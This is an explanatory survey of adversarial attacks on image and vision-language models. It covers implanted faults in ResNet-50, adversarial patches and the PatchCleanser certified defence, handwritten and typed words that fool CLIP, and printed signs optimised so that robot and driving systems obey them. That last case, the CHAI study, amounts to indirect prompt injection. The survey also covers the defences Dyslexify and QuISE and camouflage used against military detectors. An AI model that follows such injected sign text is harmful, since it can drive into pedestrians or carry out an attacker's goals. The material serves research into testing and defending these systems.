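In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) checked people's interpretations against known answers by deliberately training 12 faults into a ResNet-50 network. One fault made the network label almost any picture containing a certain smiley face as a bullfrog, and another sometimes made it label pictures with a fork as cicadas.

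Nine methods, including SNAFUE and those based on an image generator, each produced pictures meant to reveal what triggered the faults. The researchers showed these pictures to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's pictures, and another group saw the pictures from all nine.

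SNAFUE and the generator methods were among the best, but no single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. None reliably revealed the four faults triggered by a visual style, such as wood grain. People scored best on average when they saw the results of all nine methods, though the advantage could have been due to chance.

Attackers would probably find real weaknesses harder to identify. They would not have a list of eight options that included the right one, and Casper and colleagues note that deliberately implanted faults tend to be unusually strong. But attackers do not have to explain a particular fault and can use any fault they find.

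### Understanding and selection

Someone who tries enough pictures will find one that fools the network, even without understanding how the network works, so a successful patch doesn't by itself show understanding. How much of the success can be explained by trial and error depends on how similar the correct class is to the class the patch makes the network choose.

Suppose a pasted picture makes a network err 20% of the time, and the error is equally likely to be any of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels. Trying ten patches on each of 50 pictures would give about a 10% chance of producing a particular chosen label at least once. But if the chosen class resembles the correct one and the network confuses them 5% of the time, the same 500 attempts would produce about 25 successes. A single bee labelled as a fly, or a whale labelled as a shark, is therefore weak evidence of understanding the network.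 The atlas's success rate of two in five across 1,000 pictures is much stronger evidence.

Selection may also have raised SNAFUE's figures. The program appears to have used the same 50 pictures of each class both to choose its patches and to measure their success. In an extreme case where all 300 candidates had a true success rate of 35% and every trial was independent, the best ten would score about 50% by luck alone. The researchers also don't report screening 300 random natural pictures in the same way, which would show how much the search through the network's activations contributed.

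Even if a patch reliably fools a model, the explanation for why it works may be wrong. The baseball might work because of its stitching, its round outline or its brightness. Pasting in a plain white ball of the same size would help to tell which. SNAFUE sometimes produced sets of patches that shared so many features, such as brown animals, noses and green grass, that the researchers could not tell which one mattered. Mu and Andreas likewise warn against treating their formulas as "causal proof that a model is encoding a concept".

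The evidence suggests that people can understand a network's features well enough to make predictions that come true much more often than blind guesses, especially when the classes are similar. They often cannot tell why a prediction worked, but an attacker can use it without knowing why.

### A defence that ignores what the patch shows

A defender cannot list every picture that someone might paste. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that, for certain images, no patch within stated limits can change the answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides this guarantee for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture.

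PatchCleanser uses a set of masks, plain squares that hide part of the image, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. It then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it gives that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each minority answer in turn, keeps the mask that produced it and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the answer never changes, it accepts that answer.
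3. If no minority answer passes this test, it gives the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose someone pastes a baseball into such a picture of a whale. One mask covers the whole ball and produces the answer "whale", so the masks cannot all agree on "shark". If "shark" is a minority answer, its mask has left some of the ball visible. One of the second masks then hides the ball and changes the answer back to "whale", so "shark" fails the test. If "whale" is a minority answer, the mask that hides the ball leaves only clean parts of the picture visible, and the classifier still answers "whale" under any second mask, so "whale" passes.

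The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network and the defence and can fill the patch with any pixels, so it applies equally to a patch showing a baseball, a printed word or a computed pattern.

### What the guarantee costs and assumes

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the defence reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer only slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9%. The guarantee covered far fewer pictures, and fewer still as the assumed patch grew:

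| One square patch, as a share of the picture | Pictures with a guaranteed correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

These percentages are minimums, because the classifier may also answer correctly on pictures where the proof doesn't guarantee it. SNAFUE's patches covered about 15% of the picture, so a defence prepared for patches of that size would guarantee correct answers on between 20.5% and 46.1% of pictures.

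The defender must choose the patch size in advance. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide to cover any patch up to p pixels wide. For a 2% patch on a picture 224 pixels wide, p is 32. With the standard 36 masks, s is 33 and m is 64, so each mask is twice as wide as the patch. A patch larger than the defender assumed may not fit under any mask, and the guarantee no longer holds. Overestimating is safer. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the real area, accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed, although the guarantee covered fewer of them.

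The guarantee also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 pictures, it held for 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture's area, but for 49.8% against any rectangle up to that size, such as a thin strip of tape. It held for 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares. Each additional patch also requires many more combinations of masks. To cover four separate stickers, like those McAfee started with, a defender choosing four of 36 mask positions would have 58,905 possible combinations, before adding any second set of masks.

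Some hand-made changes exceed these limits. Turning all the water in a scene blue changes too much of the picture, and drawing a line across a whole animal may too.

McAfee's speed limit sign poses a different problem because a mask can hide the digit that matters. If the sign filled a picture 224 pixels wide, a 64-pixel mask could cover most of the 3, and the classifier could no longer distinguish 35 from 85. The clean picture would fail the test with pairs of masks, so the defence could not guarantee the right answer. The defence works best on objects that remain recognisable when any one part is missing.

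Checking so many masked copies also takes time. The most accurate version needed about 0.67 seconds per picture, during which a car at 35 mph travels more than 10 metres. A faster version took 0.08 seconds, but its guarantee held for only 44.3% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture.

A defence that only has to detect a patch can protect more pictures. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier detection method called Minority Reports achieved a certified rate of up to 74.3%, against about 62% for PatchCleanser. But an attacker can trigger the alarm repeatedly and leave the system without an answer. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also raises the problem of frequent calls on a fallback, and notes that masking has overtaken older methods that combine votes from parts of a picture.

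Recent work has mostly extended the masking approach. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts it to classifiers that give several labels to one picture, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for classifiers that give only one. *CertMask* (2025) looks for a more efficient arrangement of masks.

PatchCleanser's certificate requires the clean picture and its correct label. Developers can therefore measure how many test images it protects, but once the system is in use, they cannot certify a photograph that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) introduces a masking defence that can certify a recovered answer for pictures that already contain one.

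## Written words attached to objects

Finding the baseball or the traffic light took access to a network and some skill in interpreting it. Attacking a model that can read is much simpler, because an attacker can write the wrong answer on a piece of paper and attach it to the object. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. When they put a note with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. They called this a typographic attack.

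### How CLIP compares pictures with words

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together on pictures and captions from the internet. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, v. Training makes the two lists similar if the picture and caption belong together. The similarity is

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ measure how large the numbers in each list are overall. The result always lies between −1 and 1.

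To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". CLIP compares the picture with every caption and, as *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* explains, turns the scores into probabilities. For caption c, the probability is

p(c) = exp(k s_c) / Σ exp(k s_j),

where the sum covers all the captions and k is a scaling factor. If k is large, a small change in similarity can reverse the answer. Suppose k is 100 and a picture of an apple has a similarity of 0.25 to the apple caption and 0.19 to the iPod caption. CLIP is then 99.8% confident that it shows an apple. If a note changes the similarities to 0.23 and 0.27, CLIP is 98.2% confident that it shows an iPod. These similarities are invented, but they show that a word doesn't have to erase the apple from the list of numbers.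 It only has to push the other caption slightly ahead.

Written words can fool CLIP because some of its neurons respond to a concept in any form. Goh and colleagues found one that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes another that responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs across a picture of a dog made the model label the dog a piggy bank.

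Training probably encourages this. Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the brand on a packet or the name above a shop, so a model that can read will match more captions correctly. A picture of an apple with an "iPod" note on it also partly matches a caption about an iPod. Soon after the paper appeared, people found that the error was much less likely with more precise captions that mentioned both the apple and the note. CLIP had evidently detected both, but the original captions allowed it to pick only one.

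### From one apple to a thousand pictures

The handwritten notes were tried on only a few household objects. To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues had a program write a word in the same eight places on each picture. A picture of a chihuahua originally scored highest for "Chihuahua", at 17.5%, with other breeds close behind. With "pizza" written on it, the picture scored 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua".

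They then tested words on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features:

| Word added | Intended wrong answer | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These are targeted attacks, a kind that was much harder to achieve with the black lines that people copied by hand. A written word names the answer the attacker wants, or something closely associated with it. The researchers picked the words by inspecting neurons and trying out short class names, so an average word would probably do worse. Eight copies in a clear typeface are also more prominent than one handwritten note.

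Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, repeated the apple test with the word "bee", and in one case CLIP was more than 98% confident that the apple was a bee. Their other examples suggest that the word has to stand out. A small "bike" label on a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while larger labels such as "oxcart" did change it. On a crossword grid already full of words, "meat loaf" fooled CLIP only in large letters. These examples are single pictures, and some of them differ in more than one way, so they only hint at a general rule.

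Conflicting words distract people too. In the Stroop test, people take longer and make more mistakes when they name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP this task, it had a very high error rate. They pointed out that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot slow down when the task gets harder.

Typographic attacks work only on models that can read text in images, so they would not have affected most of the classifiers in the earlier cases. They need no gradients, no surrogate model and hardly any testing. Goh and colleagues described them as available to "any adversary – including six year olds".

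### Sticky notes in real photographs

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested handwriting on a much larger scale. Nine people wrote unrelated words on sticky notes, put each note next to an object and photographed both with their phones, in homes, in shops and near roads. The collection contains 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, with 206 different words or phrases, including "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

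The researchers also made two edited versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, and in the other, they replaced it with the same word in a computer typeface. The blank note is a useful control because it takes up the same space as the original but has no writing on it.

Researchers tested 99 models of CLIP's type and 12 large vision-language models, which pass a picture to a language model that can answer questions about it. Each model had to choose between the name of the photographed object and the word on a note attached to it, so random guessing would be right half the time. The CLIP-type models did well with blank notes, but handwritten words lowered their accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models chose the object in only 33.9% of the photographs and the written word in the rest.

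This format favours the attacker because the only wrong option is the word on the note. The rates therefore don't show how often a model would answer an open question with that word.

The typed words lowered the CLIP-type models' accuracy by 36 points, more than the handwriting did, presumably because typing is easier to read. Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that edited pictures are a good substitute for real notes. This is broadly right, since the two versions had the same outcome about 85% of the time among the more accurate models. But on average, the typed word succeeded where the handwriting failed in 154 pictures, and the reverse happened in only 18, so tests on edited pictures somewhat exaggerate the danger for these models. For the large vision-language models, the two versions worked about equally well.

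### Which models the notes fooled

The large vision-language models varied widely. For the first seven models here, the number in the name gives the approximate size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Correct with blank note | Correct with handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
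| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The notes affected the largest LLaVA and Gemma models much less than the smaller versions, but size alone does not explain the results. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than LLaVA 34B, and size made no noticeable difference among the 99 CLIP-type models.

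All three LLaVA models use the same vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. This encoder is the OpenAI network that scored 33.9% by itself. LLaVA 34B scored 84.9% with it, so the encoder's output must still contain plenty of information about the object. Part of the improvement may come from LLaVA receiving a separate list of numbers for each part of the picture, whereas CLIP compresses the whole picture into one list. Separate lists make it easier to tell the note from the object beside it.

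In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues tried to make LLaVA more resistant by replacing its encoder with one that had done better in their tests. The change brought no clear gain in resistance, and the model's overall performance fell.

CLIP-type models with the same design scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the handwritten notes, depending on which collection of captioned pictures their developers trained them on. A model trained on one collection scored 88.7%. After developers used OpenAI's CLIP to filter that collection, keeping the pictures it scored as good matches for their captions, the resulting model scored 71.2%. CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain the words of their captions, so the filter probably kept many examples that teach a model to read text in pictures.

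Vision transformer encoders that divide the picture into smaller squares were generally easier to fool. Among models trained on data from the same source, one with 32-pixel squares scored 74.7%, while four with 14-pixel squares scored between 61.9% and 70.9%. Smaller squares may preserve the shapes of letters better. Larger notes also fooled the models more often.

A model that reads better is not necessarily more vulnerable. Westerhoff and colleagues found that, in large vision-language models, larger language models improved both resistance to the notes and performance on reading tests. A model can read a note and still answer correctly, as long as it treats the note as one more thing in the picture and not as a description of the object.

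### Newer models and stronger text

A plain sticky note has since become a weak attack on some models. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four vision-language models on the SCAM photographs and on two collections with more elaborate text. In SceneTAP, a language model plans words that suit the scene and chooses where to put them. In the self-generated attacks, a vision-language model writes a misleading answer, which can come with a sentence supporting it. The models' accuracy was as follows:

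| Model | SCAM photographs | SceneTAP | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

The sticky notes in SCAM almost never fooled GPT-4.1-mini, but it got nearly half of the questions with self-generated text wrong. The collections use different pictures and questions, so the text does not account for the whole difference. Still, a high score on SCAM doesn't mean that a model will do well with other kinds of added text.

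The more elaborate attacks are also harder to make by hand. Someone can easily add a misleading caption to a picture before uploading it, but a paragraph of argument would look odd on a real object. SceneTAP's words are easier to print and display. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, reports that the attacks misled advanced models in physical settings as well as in edited pictures.

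*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested how more recent models read text rather than how they name objects. Each of its 300 images had two messages in the same place, one spelled in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. The six models tested included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

Ten people read the shaded message correctly in 96.3% of the images at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. The models usually read the outlined message, but none read the shaded one in more than 1% of the images, even with instructions on how to look for it. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded message in at least 93.7% of them.

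A person could therefore read two messages in a sign in this style while a model reads only one. Which one the model reads may depend on how large the sign appears in the picture. The study used one style of lettering and did not test the models on naming objects, so it can't show whether a sticky note would still fool them.

### Signs that a robot takes as commands

Some experimental robots send their camera images to a vision-language model, which writes a decision such as "stop", and other software carries it out. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a printed sign could change the decision. They assumed the attacker had black-box access to the model and knew the instructions its developers had given it, but could not touch the robot.

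Simply telling the robot what to do often failed. In one test, the researchers used DriveLM, an experimental driving system, with GPT-4o as its model. Pedestrians were crossing the road, and someone held up a sign that told the car to proceed. The system correctly decided to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system decided to proceed.

They therefore had a program search for the wording and the appearance of the sign together. Let p be the robot's instructions, I₁ to I_N different images of the same kind of scene, and t the decision the attacker wants. If a(I) is an image with the sign added, the program looks for a sign that maximises

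[number of images for which f(p, a(Iᵢ)) = t] / N.

Using many images matters because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. Etim and Szefer also wanted their universal stickers to work across many images. The finished sign is ordinary text that anyone can print, but finding the wording takes a program, as it did for the computed doodles.

In simulation, the attack success rate reached 95.5% for a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% for DriveLM and 72.8% for a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, it reached at least 87%. These are the best rates in each task, so an average sign would do less well. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. The systems were research projects, so the figures don't show how often the attack would succeed against cars on sale.

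### Misnaming an object and obeying a sign

The apple with the "iPod" note and the car that drives on at a crossing involve different failures. The note changes the model's answer about what the object is. In the car's case, the model may recognise the pedestrians correctly and still treat the sign as an instruction. Security researchers call this second failure indirect prompt injection, because the command arrives through material the model was only supposed to examine.

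A success rate for the robot's final decision can combine cases where a sign makes the model mislabel an object with cases where the model obeys the sign as an order. The aerial tracking system has to identify a particular target, so a sign could succeed as a false label without giving an order. To tell which failure occurred, a tester could ask the model to describe the scene as well as decide what to do. If the description includes the pedestrians and the model still decides to proceed, it has not mislabeled them.

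Lu and colleagues mention a clearer case, from earlier research, of a model following written instructions. Text in a picture gave the model a different task from the one the user had set, and the model did not need to mistake one object for another.

The right remedy depends on the model's task. A model that only names objects can safely ignore most writing on them, but a driving system has to follow temporary signs such as "road closed". It therefore needs a way to judge whether a sign has any authority and whether following it would be safe. The Tesla that accepted counterfeit speed limit signs had the same problem. A human driver may also believe a fake sign, but would rarely drive into pedestrians because of one.

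### Making CLIP ignore words

Several defences try to stop CLIP from identifying an object by the text attached to it. A vision transformer contains many attention heads, small units that pass information between parts of the picture. *Dyslexify* found that certain heads in the later layers pass information about written words to the summary that CLIP uses for its answer. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22.06%, without any retraining.

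Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, look for such heads by trying random features. For each head and each feature, they calculate how much every square j of the picture contributes:

contribution of square j = A_j (V_j − F).

A_j is the share of the head's attention on the square, V_j is how strongly the square carries the feature, and F is the attention-weighted average of that strength across the picture. If the large contributions fall on the added word, the head is probably passing on text. Random features are good enough because each head works with fairly short lists of numbers, so some random features will line up by chance with a feature for written words.

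The researchers then redirect the head's attention away from the picture or, in large vision-language models, replace its output with zeros. They report that this works better than earlier defences on CLIP and substantially improves how several large models answer questions about pictures with misleading text.

The stated goal of these defences is to keep errors low on both attacked and clean pictures, but an error on a clean picture means naming the object wrongly. A defence could therefore meet this goal and still damage the model's ability to read a menu or a street sign. That damage would hardly matter when CLIP is used to classify objects, but it would matter a great deal in a general assistant. These methods also require white-box access, so only the developer can apply them to a closed model.

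### Replacing the words before the model answers

Lu and colleagues designed a defence that needs only black-box access. They first examined what makes text misleading, using 600 pictures and two models. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Changing the words' appearance, such as by blurring or rotating them, raised accuracy to only 64.6%. Removing the words, or replacing them with something meaningless or neutral, raised it to 86.6%, recovering about 93% of the lost accuracy.

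In the driving test, by contrast, a sign that had failed worked after its colours were changed. The changes that Lu and colleagues made left the words readable, and their models were answering questions rather than deciding what a vehicle should do. Appearance may matter more when the model has a strong reason to stop rather than follow the sign.

They also found that text has most influence when it could answer the user's question. If someone asks what colour a cloth is, the word "red" is far more dangerous than a word that has nothing to do with colour. Their defence, QuISE, uses this finding:

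1. The model lists the text in the picture and selects the words that could affect its answer.
2. A program makes two copies of the picture and replaces those words with different irrelevant ones in each.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture.

Lu and colleagues compared QuISE with three other defences on 8,558 attacked pictures. Defense-Prefix adds a learned marker to the class names that CLIP compares with the picture, and artifact-aware prompting tells the model to check for suspicious text before it answers. The recovery rate is the share of attack-induced errors that a defence corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong.

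| Defence | Models | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | One CLIP model | 39.3% | 3.2% |
| Dyslexify | Another CLIP model | 57.9% | 1.9% |
| Artifact-aware prompting | Four vision-language models | 18.8% to 29.2% | 2.3% to 13.0% |
| QuISE | The same four models | 67.9% to 75.0% | 0.5% to 1.1% |

The comparison with the two CLIP defences is only rough, because they protected different models. The comparison with prompting is fairer, and it suggests that warning a model about misleading text does little to stop the text from influencing it. On GPT-4.1-mini, the warning lowered overall accuracy from 72.7% to 71.9%, while QuISE raised it to 85.8%. More than half of the attacked pictures contained self-generated text, so the overall figures depend heavily on that kind of attack.

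### The cost to ordinary reading

QuISE did not lower accuracy on clean pictures of aircraft, food and other objects, where the model did not need to read. Its main drawback appears when the user wants the model to read. On 1,000 questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept only 80.5% of its normal score. The harm rate in the table does not include this loss because it covers only attacked pictures.

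Requiring two copies to agree prevents a much larger loss in reading score. With a single edited copy, the model kept only 40.5% of its score, because the defence often replaced the words the user was asking about. Requiring three copies to agree preserved 83.2%, but lowered the recovery rate from 73.9% to 72.4% and needed another query. Deleting the suspicious words protected the models slightly better than QuISE did, but their retained reading scores were 37 to 42 percentage points lower.

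The agreement test works best when a question has many possible answers. If the user asks for the name on a shop sign, the two copies will show different names and probably produce different answers, so QuISE will keep the original answer. With a yes-or-no question, the copies can easily agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether a car may continue, and a genuine sign reads "road closed". Both copies would lack the warning, so both might produce "yes", and QuISE would then override a correct "no". Lu and colleagues did not test their method on driving decisions.

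## Disguises against military image recognition

A person or vehicle can sometimes evade a detector by looking unlike anything in its training data. The best-known military examples come from anecdotes and press reports, and very few measurements support them.

### Marines who did not walk

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed under its Squad X programme to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Scharre heard about the test from Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office.

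Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. According to Business Insider, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. The system detected none of the eight Marines who took part. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had cut for cover.

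Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, meaning that the inputs differed from the system's training data. Training gives more weight to features the examples share. If nearly all of them show upright people with moving legs, a detector can do well in training by relying on that outline. A somersaulting Marine still has a head, arms and legs, but they are arranged differently, so the detector's score for "person" may never reach the threshold. Root similarly said that a tank looks the same when it moves, whereas a walking person looks different from a standing one.

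The cardboard box hid the people inside, so even a detector trained on every human posture would have had nothing to recognise. A moving box would have made a guard suspicious. Training on more postures would help against somersaults, but detecting the box would require developers to think of including moving boxes in the training data.

This was a purely manual modification, but the Marines had provided the training data, so they knew exactly what it contained. An intruder would have to guess, but could reasonably assume that most pictures of people show them upright.

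The evidence is a story that an official told Scharre, and the press coverage repeats his book. The only published result is that the system missed all eight Marines, but some of them moved in pairs, so these were not eight independent trials. The coverage gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up to the robot undisguised that day, so it is impossible to say how much the disguises helped. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

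### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with car tyres on its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. The purpose of the tyres was unclear. Business Insider reported that some observers thought they might confuse image-matching weapons, while others thought they might act as shields.

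An image-matching weapon takes a picture of the target area as it approaches and compares the picture with stored images. Radio jamming does not affect this, so the defender has to change what appears in the picture. Tyres laid on an aircraft could break up its outline enough to prevent a match. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* points out that Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets. At about the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine also began using a version of its Neptune missile that reportedly does the same.

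In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said during a public discussion of AI that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treated this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore was describing an effect on computer vision models, not Russia's reasons for using tyres. She gave no error rate and named no model or weapon. A model that recognises planes in overhead photographs may work differently from a missile's image matcher, so tyres could fool one and not the other.

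Other Russian deceptions lend some support to the image-matching explanation. At the same base, Engels-2, Russia painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac. These could attract a weapon or mislead an analyst but could not shield anything. They resemble the appearing attacks on cars, while the tyres resemble hiding attacks. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* also cites Black Sea Fleet warships. Russia had covered large areas of them with dark, infrared-suppressing paint, probably to break up their outlines, though that purpose is also the outlet's inference.

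Both explanations could be true, since tyres might stop a missile from recognising an aircraft and also absorb some of the damage from a small drone. To test them, researchers would need to compare recognition rates for the same aircraft with and without tyres, and measure how well tyres protect a wing. Nobody appears to have published either test, or evidence that a weapon missed an aircraft because of the tyres.

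### Striped trucks in 2026

In late May 2026, photographs showed a newer disguise, bold white stripes on Russian army trucks. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KamAZ trucks, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both extending over the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front, and some of its drones used AI to help find targets.

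The press called the paint "dazzle camouflage", after a scheme the British navy introduced in 1917, which made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed. The paint on the trucks presumably has a different aim. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", so it no longer looks like the images the classifier learned from. Scharre explains the Marines' success the same way.

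The reasoning is plausible, but there is no public evidence that the paint has saved a truck. Even the Russian channel Military Informant, which reported the stripes, thought they were unlikely to affect current drones, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, as saying the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way". Kolesnyk has an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures. His claim could be true even if the paint fools software, because a pilot watching the video can still see the truck.

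Loss figures do not settle the question either. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026) cites Ukrainian military reports that Russia lost 12,867 fuel vehicles and fuel tanks in June 2026, compared with 3,395 in June 2025. These totals do not separate striped trucks from plain ones, and Ukraine was also carrying out more strikes. A useful comparison would need the share of striped trucks and the share of plain trucks that drones detected on the same roads with the same sensors.

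The sensor matters because paint may do little to hide a warm engine. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the result would also depend on how the drone combined its sensors and whether the paint reduced the truck's heat signature.

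People still take part in many of these attacks. Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe that a human always authorises a strike. Operators of the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks, can confirm or change the target the software picks. Stripes would therefore help most while software searches a large area without a person watching closely. Newdick notes that they make a truck more conspicuous to a person looking at the picture.

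### A measured loss of recognition

Published tests on real photographs show that ordinary camouflage can sharply reduce a detector's performance. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its shape visible.

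The detector's mean average precision, which reflects both how well it names the vehicles and how accurately it locates them, fell from 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles of the same seven types. Foliage and netting lowered the score most, probably because they break up the edges and outlines that the detector relies on.

The researchers then tested whether training on artificial camouflage would help. Qwen, an image-editing model, added camouflage to the original training photographs. For comparison, a simple program drew black bars across them. Mixing either kind of edited picture into the training set gave these scores:

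| Training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| With black bars added to some | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| With Qwen's camouflage added to some | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |

The last column can be lower than the three before it because it ranks the detections from all the camouflaged pictures together.

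Qwen's pictures recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points, or about 44%, without reducing performance on ordinary vehicles. The black bars recovered about 19%, although they looked nothing like camouflage. The bars probably forced the detector to recognise a vehicle from whichever parts remained visible, which would help against many disguises.

These results do not show how well stripes would work against a drone. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles were usually still easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart, such as one tank from another, whereas a drone used to find trucks may not have to identify the exact model. But drone images are taken from above and often from far away, so they show less detail. Stein and colleagues tested only one detector and did not test striped paint.

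### What retraining can and cannot do

A disguise that works because it is unfamiliar loses its advantage once the detector has learned from enough examples of it. If developers add pictures of striped trucks with the label "truck", training gives more weight to features that the paint leaves intact, such as the shape of the cab. If the stripes appear on army trucks and almost nothing else, training can also make them raise the detector's score, much as typical spam words do in a spam filter. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to look for the pattern itself.

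The developers first have to notice the disguise and collect examples. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys said that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and that any specific paint job would have only "a brief shelf life". Image editing could speed up the collection of examples. Stein and colleagues used 1,080 artificial pictures made from their 360 photographs, and got most of the improvement without photographs of real camouflage.

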